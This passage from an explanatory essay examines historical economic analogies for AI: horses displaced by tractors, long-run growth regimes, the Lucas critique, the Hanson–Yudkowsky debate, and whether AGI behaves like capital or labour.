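| 1920 to 1940 | 44% | 3% |
| 1940 to 1950 | 46% | 6% |
| 1950 to 1958 | 57% | 10% |

The decline was slow at first because early tractors were huge and could plough a field but not weed between rows of crops. In 1915 a tractor maker still assured farmers in a booklet that they would always need some horses for light jobs. The Farmall tractor of 1924 could work among growing crops, and later models could do more of the remaining jobs. Yet in 1940 there was still only one tractor for every four farms, and farms had an average of two work animals each. Most of the collapse came after the slow start, which was therefore a poor guide to whether horses were safe.

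In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that workers would lose their central place in production much as horses had lost theirs on the farm. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) also warned against taking comfort from rising productivity. He divided a constant harvest by the falling number of horses and showed that their "productivity" rose even as farmers got rid of them. The productivity of telephone operators would likewise rise as they were dismissed, becoming infinite when none were left.

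The comparison fits best on pay. In the LessWrong essay's example, a horse can plough 1 acre or carry 5 ton-miles of freight in a day, while a tractor can plough 5 acres or carry 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but a farmer who already has both should let the horse plough an acre, because this frees the tractor to carry another 10 ton-miles. The horse is still useful, but the farmer will sell it if those 10 ton-miles earn less than it costs to keep the horse. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, and even this did not save most horses. Similarly, a person could still be useful in an economy full of AI without earning enough to live on.

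People have several advantages that horses lacked, including the ability to use new technology. *What about the horses*, another LessWrong essay, points out that farmers earn good money even though food has become cheap, because a farmer can drive a tractor and a horse can't. This advantage lasts only as long as a person with a machine does better than the machine alone.

People can also protect themselves from falling wages by owning the machines, but only if they own enough of them. Leontief described an Iowa farm family that worked much shorter hours than fifty years earlier and might even have earned less in wages, but lived far better on the income from its equipment. Conversable Economist adds, as Leontief did not, that about 90 percent of the family's neighbours had left farming over those fifty years.

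Unlike horses, people also have money to spend, and those who grow rich from AI may spend some of their income on live music, handmade goods or other things they want from a human being. In *You are not a horse*, excerpted in *AI and the future of labor demand* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that demand for human labour would reach zero only if no dollar spent anywhere paid for human work at any point in the supply chain.

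Demand for horses did not reach zero. Csorba reports that about 85 percent of the horses and mules on farms still did at least a day's farm work in 1956, though most farms that used them did so for fewer than ten days that year. Demand for human work could likewise shrink a great deal without disappearing.

Finally, Leontief wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses" because they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and support workers' incomes. Voting gives people a way to share in the gains even if the market pays them little, provided they keep political power and use it. Besiroglu worries that they might not keep it, because a government with AI could suppress protests and would depend less on workers.

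The horse comparison is mostly about who earns what, and the electricity comparison is about total growth, so they don't contradict each other. American income per person grew at its usual 2 percent a year while tractors replaced horses, so steady growth did not protect the horses. Their disappearance also doesn't suggest that growth will speed up when machines replace people, because horses did not do research or design tractors.

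### Checking whether the mechanism is still there

A sensible way to judge any of these analogies is to identify what caused the old result and check whether that cause is still present. Horses lost their work because engines could eventually do almost all of it for less than the cost of keeping a horse. AI has not yet done this to people, but the fact that workers have found new tasks in the past does not guarantee that it won't. Factories were slow to benefit from electricity because old buildings remained usable and people had to learn new designs. A forecaster who expects firms to take forty years to benefit from AI should be able to identify something that will delay them for that long.

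The rule is harder to apply to the growth rate, because several mechanisms could explain steady 2 percent growth. The balance in Clancy's model would continue if automation were slow but end if machines could do everything. If Jones's pessimistic suggestion is right, even a very impressive AI might only keep growth from falling.

Besiroglu thinks growth depends on the number of people available to work and have ideas, which can't rise by more than a few percent a year. Electricity and computers did not change this because they could not replace people. AI that could replace people would remove the limit, since firms can build computers much faster than a population can grow.

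These accounts fit the past 150 years about equally well but imply very different futures. To settle which is right, it would help to know how much of the work of research and production still needs people as AI improves, and how quickly that share is falling. More data on electricity or computers will add little.

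## Earlier changes of growth regime and what theory foresaw

Whether growth looks steady depends on where the record begins. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, but growth in the world economy has sped up greatly since people began to farm. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of world output back to 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. They start at $1.6 billion a year, from 4 million people living on $400 each, and reach $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019. Roodman also explains these figures in a plainer account for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

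| Period | Average growth of world output per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE to 1820 | 0.05% | 1,300 |
| 1820 to 2019 | 2.3% | 30 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 3.7% | 19 |

Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth in these data first passed 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. An economist who looks only at growth since 1870 will expect it to stay at 2 or 3 percent, but will expect another acceleration if the record starts in 5000 BCE.

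Whether growth looks steady also depends on how it is measured. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) finds that TFP rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, and that these amounts became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this view, percentage growth slows within each regime, and the regime has changed twice in the last two centuries.

### How good the early figures are

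The early figures are mostly guesses. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, reviewed six series of world population and found that most estimates are adjusted versions of older ones. One widely used book's figure for the time before 10,000 BCE rests partly on how densely gorillas live today. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced a standard set of estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph. Roodman uses a margin of error of 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

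Incomes are even harder to estimate. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating world GDP, one million B.C. — Present*, projected the relation between income and population growth in later data backwards. He estimated that average income rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while the economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that it fell from $467 to $453. DeLong's method assumes that income drives population growth, and Roodman sets prehistoric income at subsistence, so neither series can be used to test whether early people lived at subsistence.

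Even without ancient data, we can infer that growth in income per person must have been close to zero for most of history. If income had always grown at 2 percent a year, people who lived at ten times the starvation level in 1870 would have had ancestors at the starvation level in 1754 and below it in 1700. Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones cited in earlier sections) credits this argument to the economist Lant Pritchett in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*.

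### The Malthusian economy

Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, gave the classic explanation in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). We can illustrate it with the farming economy from the first section, where 800 farmers work a fixed amount of land and grow 630 kilograms of grain each. Suppose that births equal deaths at this income.

1. A better plough raises every harvest by 30 percent, so each farmer has 819 kilograms.
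2. Better-fed families have more surviving children, and the population grows.
3. The amount of land stays the same, so the average harvest falls.
4. At 1,600 farmers, the average would have been 486 kilograms with the old plough and is about 630 with the new one. Births match deaths again, and the population stops growing.

The plough has doubled the population without making anyone richer in the long run.

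Income per person is y = A(X/L)^α, where A is technology, X is land, L is the number of people and α measures how much output depends on land. If y always returns to the same level, population grows at 1/α times the rate at which technology improves. If α is one third, technology that improves by 0.03 percent a year lets population grow by about 0.1 percent a year, which is Newberry's typical rate for the farming era.

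The model describes that era well. World population rose roughly a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, but Maddison's estimate of average income in 1500 is only $566. The model also explains why survivors of the Black Death in Europe seem to have become richer, since fewer people shared the same land.

Three assumptions of the Malthusian model failed after 1800. One was that technology improves slowly. Malthus believed that population could double in 25 years where land was plentiful, which is 2.8 percent a year. If land's share of output is one third, technology that improves by more than about 0.9 percent a year would make output grow faster than even that population. Land also became less of a limit, because coal, factories and imported grain let British output grow without more British fields. And from about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes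 rose. Roodman reports that births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

### What an economist could have predicted in the 1790s

Malthus applied his theory to Britain, starting with a population of 7 million. He argued that the population could double every 25 years, while the food supply could at best grow by enough to feed another 7 million people every 25 years. Without checks, there would be 112 million people after a century and food for only 35 million, so famine, disease or restraint would have to keep the population down. In 1901 Great Britain had 37 million people, and their average income had more than doubled since 1820.

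A careful economist in 1798 had good reason to agree with Malthus, whose reasoning was sound and seemed to fit all of recorded history. Steam engines and cotton mills already existed, but earlier inventions had ended in larger populations rather than richer ones. The best available forecast was that wages would return to subsistence unless technology kept improving faster than population could grow, or people chose to have fewer children. The French philosopher Condorcet, whom Malthus was answering, had suggested in 1795 that people would one day choose to limit births. An economist could therefore have listed the ways in which the theory might fail, but had little basis for predicting when it would fail or how rich people would become.

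Extrapolating the trend would not have helped much either. When Roodman fits his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is at the 95th percentile of the simulated outcomes, so a forecaster using this model would have given growth at least that fast about a 5 percent chance.

### Ricardo changes his mind about machinery

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the next generation, at first believed that machinery benefits every class by making goods cheaper. In a chapter he added to his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, he argued that machinery could harm workers and that their fear of it was "conformable to the correct principles of political economy".

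His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. The workers produce £15,000 of food and other necessaries a year, which leaves £2,000 of profit. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine worth £7,500, while the other half produce goods worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before, but after spending the usual £2,000 has only £5,500 left for next year's wages instead of £13,000, so more than half of the workers lose their jobs.

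With hardly any precedent, Ricardo worked out that a machine could be profitable for its owner and still reduce the demand for labour. He still opposed discouraging machinery, which he warned would drive capital abroad. He expected owners to pay for most of it gradually out of savings. British wages did lag behind output per worker until about 1840. But Ricardo also expected growth to end as farming spread to worse land, so he did not foresee the new growth regime.

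### Theories that explain the escape afterwards

Economists now have theories that produce both the long stagnation and the escape from it. In the "unified growth theory" of Oded Galor and David Weil, a larger population produces more ideas, so technological progress gradually speeds up. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make education much more valuable. Parents then have fewer children and school them for longer, population growth slows, and income per person rises. In another theory, by Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, once technology is good enough, firms switch from a production method that depends heavily on land to one that doesn't.

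These theories help explain the Industrial Revolution, but they were built to reproduce a transition whose outcome was already known. Someone with a similar theory beforehand could not necessarily have predicted when it would happen. In one of Roodman's simulations, population starts at 1 and technology, capital and skills each start at 0.03117, and the economy takes off around 1800. If those three start at 0.03107 instead, it never takes off. A forecaster would therefore need to know the starting values to within a fraction of 1 percent, and Roodman found no way to tell which outcome would follow without running the simulation.

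### Extrapolating from one regime to the next

Some researchers have looked for a pattern in the transitions without trying to explain their causes. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The population growth rate peaked in 1968, eight years after the forecast, and has since fallen by half. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data to 2023. He found that population had followed this kind of curve only since about 1700, and now predicts a peak around 2030.

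In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson treated history as a series of regimes, each with its own constant growth rate. He fitted a combination of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BCE, with extra parameters for how abruptly one regime gives way to the next.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
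|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

If the next speed-up is about as large as one of these, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow several million times larger in a year. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials to the same data, which gave possible doubling times from about 18 days to 4 years. By one of his methods, the next mode should have begun by 1996, and by another it is due around 2070. In a later version, Hanson wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" such a change within a century.

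Hanson checked his method by fitting it only to data up to 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and the version Hanson preferred predicted 22-fold growth. Output grew 37-fold. But industrial growth was already well under way by 1900, so the check did not test whether the method could predict a new regime. The preferred version also implies that growth is still speeding up towards a doubling about every six years, or roughly 12 percent a year, as Hanson repeated in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*. There is little sign of this so far, since world output took 19 years to double after 2000.

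Roodman instead assumed one continuous process, in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Suppose world output Y grows at the rate sY^B, where s is a positive constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output reaches infinity at a definite date. Roodman added depreciation and random shocks, so that a plague, for example, can delay later growth. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. The median date for infinite output is 2047.

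Errors in the ancient data make little difference to this date. Raising or lowering every estimate in line with its margin of error moves it only to between 2043 and 2050. The larger problem is that growth since 1960 has been slower than the pattern implies. If we ignore shocks and depreciation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × current growth rate). At the 3.7 percent growth of the early 2000s, that is 49 years, or 2068 if we count from 2019. For the date to be 2047, the world economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019.

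AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* contains a similar warning. Extrapolating from growth between 1300 and 1950 predicts an explosion in growth in the late twentieth century, but none occurred then.

Roodman does not believe that output will become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rises with its size is unstable and might collapse instead of exploding. In a related model of his where growth uses up natural resources, output takes off and then falls to almost nothing.

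### The loop from output to people to ideas

Davidson offers a reason why growth sped up for so long and then stopped speeding up. Until about 1880, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas raised output again. This loop is strong because everyone can use the same idea at once. Roodman gives an example in which technology and all the other inputs start at 1 and output is also 1. If investment doubles the workers, skills and capital, output doubles, and if technology doubles too, output quadruples. With four times the output to invest, technology and the other inputs each grow by 4 instead of 1, tripling from 2 to 6, so output rises ninefold, to 36.

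When richer families began to have fewer children, extra output no longer produced extra people. Davidson argues that with AI able to replace workers, extra output would again add labor, and so further output, because firms could spend it on building more AI systems.

| Period | What more output leads to | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | More people, who have more ideas | Speeds up |
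| Since about 1880 | Richer people, but not more of them | Roughly steady |
| If AI can replace workers | More AI systems, which have more ideas | Speeds up |

Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) had already made the argument less formally. The argument is attractive because it explains both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed with a single mechanism. It also reverses the usual historical objection, since faster growth would be a return to an older pattern.

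The best evidence Davidson cites for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had long been isolated from each other. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 was the same as their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, a match that would happen by chance 1 time in 120. But Davidson notes that Eurasia also had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking.

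Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration to explain. He argues that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well, and that the theory exaggerates the role of new ideas in early growth. Commenting on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a model with separate jumps has more parameters and should therefore fit better, so fitting only equally well counts against that model. Roodman, who also commented, accepts that growth may have sped up in episodes, partly because his own model fails to predict nineteenth-century growth.

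If Garfinkel is right, AI could still start a loop, but the historical record would give us much less reason to expect it, because AI would not be restoring one that had driven growth for millennia. Davidson puts the chance that such AI would bring growth above 30 percent a year at more than a third.

### Tenfold or three percentage points

Davidson also uses the record to answer people who think 30 percent growth is too extreme to consider. Growth has already risen from 0.3 to 3 percent, he argues, so another tenfold rise is not out of the question. Benjamin Jones objects that ratios mean little when the starting number is close to zero. If growth had started at 0.03 percent, it would have risen a hundredfold, but the increase would still have been about 3 percentage points. The record therefore shows that growth can rise by 3 points, but it includes no rise close to 30.

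Jones also notes that 30 percent annual growth would make income per person about a thousand times higher after 25 years, whereas American income today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to survive. He considers a decade of such growth more plausible than a sustained period.

Davidson accepts that the ratio depends heavily on the starting rate. He suggests counting only rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which rules out starting rates close to zero. He also imagines two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3 percent. One argues that growth has already risen tenfold and could do so again. The other wrongly doubts this, because growth has only ever risen by 0.3 points and a rise of 3 points has no precedent.

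Jones's objection weakens the argument from ratios, but his own measure is no more reliable as a limit, because a rule based on percentage points would have failed in the nineteenth century. Von Foerster's assumption that growth would keep accelerating also failed, in the twentieth century.

### What two or three transitions can support

The record contains two clear transitions, to farming and to industry, or three if we count the spread of language. Farming arose separately in several regions, which adds a few cases, but industry spread from one place. With so few transitions, the estimated chance of another depends heavily on whether we measure their frequency per year or per doubling of world output. Hanson's data contain two transitions in about two million years. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of another by 2100 is less than 1 in 10,000. But world output doubled only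 about 26 times over the same period, and at the recent pace it will double about four more times by 2100. Using the rate per doubling, the chance is about 1 in 4.

Counting in doublings makes sense if, as Hanson suggests, a new regime becomes possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, but two transitions are too few to establish this. We know from the record that growth can change greatly, but we have far too little data to predict the date or speed of the next change. Davidson's argument doesn't depend on counting transitions, and we can test part of it directly by checking whether more spending on AI produces more research, as more food once produced more people.

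## Whether a theory fitted to one economy holds in another

Malthus's theory agreed with nearly all of recorded history and then failed within a few decades. Any model fitted to past data could fail in the same way, because it predicts well only while its structural parameters (the numbers it treats as fixed) stay fixed. If a parameter never changed during the period the data cover, the data can't show what would happen if it did.

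### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas made this problem famous in 1976. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, explained it with an example from American football, quoted by the Japanese blogger himaginary (2017) in *アメフトがミクロ的基礎付けについて教えてくれること*. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If it is still far short on the fourth down and close to its own end of the field, it usually kicks the ball away. Someone who has watched Houston do this many times can predict, without understanding the game, that it will do the same next week against a team it has never played. But if the league changed the rules, for instance by allowing six downs, Houston would have no reason to kick on the fourth, and its past play would be a poor guide. To predict what Houston would do then, a forecaster would have to know what the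 team is trying to achieve.

Lucas was criticising the large statistical models that economists used to advise governments. Suppose unemployment is 5 percent when inflation is what people expect, and falls by half a point for every point of inflation above that. If people have long expected inflation of 2 percent, the data will fit this line:

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

A government that treats the line as a law will think it can cut unemployment to 3 percent by raising inflation to 6 percent. This works until people expect 6 percent inflation, and then unemployment returns to 5 percent. The 6 in the equation is 5 plus half of expected inflation, so the policy changes a number the economists assumed was fixed. Ragnar Frisch had made the same argument in 1938, according to the encyclopedia article *Lucas critique*, but Lucas showed how much policy advice it undermined.

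Lucas's remedy was to build models on "deep" parameters that describe people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. The blog post *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015) argues that his critique applies to these models too. Lucas wanted models that would stay accurate when policy changed, so he could reasonably hold technology constant. But AI is a change in technology, and it may alter the parameters that his remedy takes as given.

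### Which numbers in a growth model might AI change?

Coey asks this about the model that Jones and Tonetti fitted to more than forty years of data. In that model, research produces new ideas according to the equation

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

R is the amount of research, Q is the stock of existing ideas and q is a constant. The parameter λ measures how much extra research adds to the flow of ideas. The parameter φ measures how existing ideas affect the difficulty of finding new ones, and it is negative if they make new ones harder to find. Coey suggests that AI could raise λ by directing research towards more promising questions, and raise φ by helping scientists find and combine earlier work.

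Small changes in these parameters greatly affect how fast ideas grow. If research grows at a steady rate, the stock of ideas eventually grows at λ/(1 − φ) times that rate, as long as φ is below 1. With λ = 1 and research growing by 4 percent a year, ideas eventually grow by 2 percent a year if φ is −1, 4 percent if φ is 0, and 8 percent if φ is 0.5. An economist could measure φ perfectly over the past forty years and still misjudge the growth rate for the next forty by a factor of four if φ rose from −1 to 0.5.

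Coey's evidence that AI is changing either parameter is anecdotal so far. AI could instead leave both unchanged and only increase R, by doing research that people would otherwise have done. The fitted equation would then still hold, with a larger value of R. A model can handle a large increase in one of its inputs more easily than a change in how those inputs affect the result.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on which theories to trust

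In late 2008, Robin Hanson, the economist who divided history into a series of growth modes, debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about how likely a single AI was to go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent. Much of the debate was about which theories they were entitled to use.

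Yudkowsky had dismissed comparisons between AI and past events as superficial. Hanson replied in "Abstraction, Not Analogy" that every theory ignores some details, and that its purpose determines which ones it should ignore. We need a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but to decide whether to hold it up in a thunderstorm, we need to know that it is long and conducts electricity. AI, farming and industry look very different, but they might be alike in the ways that matter for predicting growth. Hanson claimed that growth economics offers suitable abstractions and that thousands of researchers have spent decades testing them.

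In "Test Near, Apply Far", he added that new theories are far too easy to invent. A physicist who explains the great voids in space with a new kind of matter should first look for that matter nearby. Likewise, a forecaster should rely on theories that have already worked on familiar cases, because the distant future offers no chance to correct a bad one.

Yudkowsky answered that a theory's record counts only where the same causes are still at work. In an earlier post, *The Outside View's Domain*, he accepted that previous textbooks are a good guide to how late the next one will be. But someone who always finishes their Christmas shopping a day early can't infer that they will finish a textbook a day early too. In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, he distinguished two ways to predict that hemlock will kill Socrates. We can note that it killed other people, or we can know what it does to nerves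 and muscles. The second method would work even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock.

He applied this to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He wrote that the law's record comes entirely from "human neurons running at the same speed". If engineers could think a million times faster, he argued, progress should speed up, but he declined to say by how much. He thought reasoning about causes in a new situation could support only loose conclusions like this one.

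In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky pointed out that several theories fit the history of Moore's law equally well. They differ sharply about what would happen if computers did the research:

| What the doublings depend on | If computers do the research |
|---|---|
| The passage of time | The pace stays the same |
| Spending on factories and research | The pace rises only if spending grows faster |
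| The amount of thinking researchers do | The pace rises as the computers get faster |

Suppose that chip progress depends only on how fast researchers think, and that chips double in speed every 18 months. Once the researchers are AIs running on those chips, the next doublings take 18 months, 9 months, 4.5 months and so on, and the total never exceeds three years. But engineers would still need time to build factories and test chips, so the intervals could not keep halving. We can't learn from the historical record how much the pace would rise, because the speed of human thought never varied.

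Yudkowsky then asked Hanson which tested theory could predict how Moore's law would have gone if computers had been able to do human-level research from 1970. Hanson offered a simple growth model of his own, built from standard parts. Yudkowsky objected that it treated AI as a growing supply of cheap workers and left out the possibility that AI thinks faster than people. Hanson replied that economists normally use a single quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours and their speed. Yudkowsky thought this was wrong for research, because a hundred times as many researchers don't achieve what the original group would in a hundred times as long. Hanson accepted that a model could reasonably treat research differently. Standard parts therefore need testing again when someone uses them for a new purpose, so Hanson's rule is harder to apply than it sounds.

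When Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence with theories tested only before humans existed, Hanson conceded that such observers might not have foreseen it well. Hanson also put the chance that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he could not think of a historical case in which reasoning about causes had beaten extrapolation across a change like this. Malthus's failure is a partial example of such a case, though nobody in 1798 could have worked out how fast the new economy would grow.

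Hanson was right that a forecaster with no tested theory can invent one to suit almost any conclusion. But tests in an economy where only people do research can't establish how an economy grows when machines do it. Hanson himself wrote in a later essay, *Vet Abstractions*, that the reliability of abstract reasoning varies with context "in complex ways".

### Kulveit's objection to the choice of variables

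The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit took the criticism further in a 2026 essay, arguing that AGI may make the variables themselves unsuitable. He describes an economic model as a projection of a very complicated world onto about ten numbers and a few equations. Choosing which features of the world to keep is harder than solving the equations, and economists learned to make that choice in economies run by people.

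Economists studying competition, for example, usually assume that sellers are separate, and expect lower prices when there are more of them. But firms may be able to copy an AI system, merge it with another or run thousands of instances. If ten shops let the same system set their prices, an economist could count ten competitors or one, and would predict very different prices depending on the count. Better estimates of the model's parameters would not settle which count is right. Kulveit has similar doubts about who counts as a consumer and what keeps property secure.

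He objects when people present a narrow model as a forecast of the whole economy. His examples are Acemoglu's low forecast and Trammell's essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which is about a far more automated economy, so he is not simply accusing economists of underestimating AI. He has no objection to a narrow model whose author states clearly where it applies, or to a broad analysis that includes politics and military technology.

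Kulveit illustrates how badly such forecasts can go wrong with a hypothetical analysis that rests on ten assumptions. Each assumption has a 60 percent chance of being right and could reverse the result if wrong. The analysis then holds in 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, of possible worlds.

This calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but many of them probably aren't. If people keep control of their governments, secure property and clearly separate firms both become more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that the future economy works much like today's, and that each assumption has a 95 percent chance of holding if it does and a 25 percent chance if it doesn't. Each assumption still has a 60 percent chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 30 percent, fifty times Kulveit's figure. Treating assumptions as independent can also overstate the chance that they all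 hold. Kulveit notes that some economists combine assumptions that conflict with each other, which makes them even less likely to hold together.

The calculation also requires every failed assumption to change the result. If each failed assumption had only a one in five chance of doing so, the result would still have a (1 − 0.4 × 0.2)^10, or 43 percent, chance of holding. A commenter on the essay asked for examples of models whose conclusions would change, and doubted that forecasts of explosive growth or a falling share of income for workers depend on whether some consumers are AI systems. Kulveit answered that he had not wanted to focus the essay on individual papers, but he pointed to analyses of Acemoglu's and Trammell's work by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and endorsed many of the points about Trammell. He personally judges that the unstated central assumptions have roughly a 1 in 1,000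 chance of holding in Acemoglu's work and a 1 in 100 chance in Trammell's. Even when a crucial assumption fails, the conclusion may still be true for another reason.

### "It takes a model to beat a model"

Economists often answer critics with this slogan, and Coey quotes it after listing his own complaints. Naming what a model leaves out is much easier than building one that includes it and still gives an answer. Critics of economics have been short of models too. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* quotes a 2010 review by Sandberg, who found "a notable lack of models" of how AI systems might design ever smarter successors.

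Hanson gave a related defence in a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2016). He called growth theory imperfect but the best tool available for explaining large changes in an economy. He said that many economic models contain quantities that could in principle push each other up explosively, but that they rarely do in practice. He thought that people who work in technology find sudden takeoffs plausible partly because they have less experience with such models.

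One economist who commented on Kulveit's essay thought that a small change to an established model is much easier to publish than a new model, because reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and editors avoid risk. This economist has proposed a model that replaces capital and labour with hardware and software. If journals do tend to reject unfamiliar models, the similarity of published models is weaker evidence that their shared assumptions are right.

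The slogan is reasonable advice about which model to use, but not about how far to trust that model. If a visitor to Lyon has only a map of Paris, it is the best map available, but the visitor should still ask for directions. Kulveit thinks that people who rely on most current models of an economy with AGI end up more confused than those who admit they don't know.

### Which economic claims travel best

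Both sides of these debates tend to speak of economics as a single thing that either applies to AI or doesn't. Its claims actually depend on very different conditions:

| Kind of claim | Example | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting identity | Everything one party spends, another receives | Only the definitions |
| Opportunity cost | A chip that runs a research agent can't serve customers at the same time | Something useful is scarce |
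| Incentives | Firms use AI where it lowers their costs | Those who decide gain from the saving |
| Measured elasticity | Capital replaces labour only with difficulty | What machines and people can do |
| Institution | Hospitals adopt new devices slowly | Laws, contracts and habits |

Accounting identities are true by definition, so no technology can make them false, although AI could make some of the quantities they relate less interesting. Opportunity cost is almost as certain to still apply, because even if firms can copy AI workers at will, each copy needs chips and electricity that could be used for something else.

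Claims about incentives can explain why a hospital might ignore a cheaper AI system if its insurers won't pay for the scans that the system reads. But these claims extend to AI systems that make their own decisions only if those systems respond to incentives roughly as people and firms do.

A theory's elasticities and its assumptions about institutions are the parts least likely to hold in another economy. AI could directly change one important elasticity, how easily capital replaces labour. Institutions can last for decades or change with a single law, so past delays are a guide only while the rules and habits that caused them remain.

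The claims most likely to hold in another economy, such as accounting identities and opportunity cost, are also the least informative. They can't produce a growth rate on their own, so every numerical forecast also relies on less reliable kinds of claims. Acemoglu's formula requires little more than fairly small changes and competitive firms that keep their costs down, but his forecast also depends on what GPT-4 could do and how readily firms would adopt it. Forecasts of 30 percent growth have the same weakness, because they depend on how easily machines replace people and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

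## Capital, labour and comparative advantage when workers can be copied

How easily machines replace people is a question about capital and labour, which economists have rarely had trouble telling apart. We think of workers as able to learn a new job, notice what needs doing and decide how to do it, though raising and training another one takes about twenty years. We think of a machine as something that has an owner, can be built quickly in a factory, and usually does only the job it was designed for.

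AI that could do any job would learn and decide as workers do, but firms could own it and build more of it. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* describes this as capital becoming a more general substitute for labour. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for systems that do workers' tasks but that people can own and accumulate. In its model, as machines take over more tasks, more of the economy's saving comes from machines' earnings.

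Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, uses three production functions to explain why wages are high today and why they might not stay high:

| Era | Production function | What is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Y = A F(T, L) | Land (T), because people multiply until wages reach subsistence |
| Industry | Y = A F(K, L) | Labour (L), because machines multiply faster than people |
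| AGI | Y = A F(K, L + M) | Neither capital nor labour, because machines (M) do workers' jobs |

In the last equation, adding a billion machines increases the supply of work as much as adding a billion people. Wages in rich countries have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. On this account, they rose partly because workers became more productive and partly because nobody could manufacture more workers.

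### Two good intuitions that conflict

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shows how the words "labour" and "capital" lead to opposite forecasts. Economists know that when a population grows, wages may dip for a while but recover as people find new productive things to do. They also know that when demand for a manufactured product grows, its price may jump for a while but falls again as manufacturers expand and learn to make it more cheaply. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would be expensive only until new factories opened.

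Byrnes asks what would happen to the price of an hour of AGI, by which he means the chips, electricity and remotely controlled robots that together can do what an ambitious adult does. If AGI is like labour, its price should stay high, because it will keep finding valuable new things to do. If it is like a manufactured good such as socks, its price should fall towards the cost of making it. Byrnes guesses that this cost would be well under 10 cents an hour, based on how much calculation a human brain does.

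New uses would push the demand curve to the right while new factories pushed the supply curve to the right, and the price would depend on which moved faster. Suppose buyers spend a certain total on AI work whatever its price. If new uses double that total in a year and factories double the number of machines, the price of a machine-hour stays the same. If factories triple it instead, the price falls by a third. The amount of AI work grows in either case, and Byrnes concludes that the world economy would grow by much more than 100 percent a year. This contradicts a third intuition, that growth is steady, so he thinks economists must give up at least one of the three.

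Byrnes also says that this market has no equilibrium, meaning that neither curve would stop moving until factories and solar panels covered the Earth. Buyers and sellers could still agree on a price every day, as they do in any growing market. His argument doesn't establish how fast the curves would move, which depends on how quickly firms can build chip factories and power stations. But it does show that we can't predict the price of AI work just by deciding whether to call it capital or labour.

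### Hardware and software

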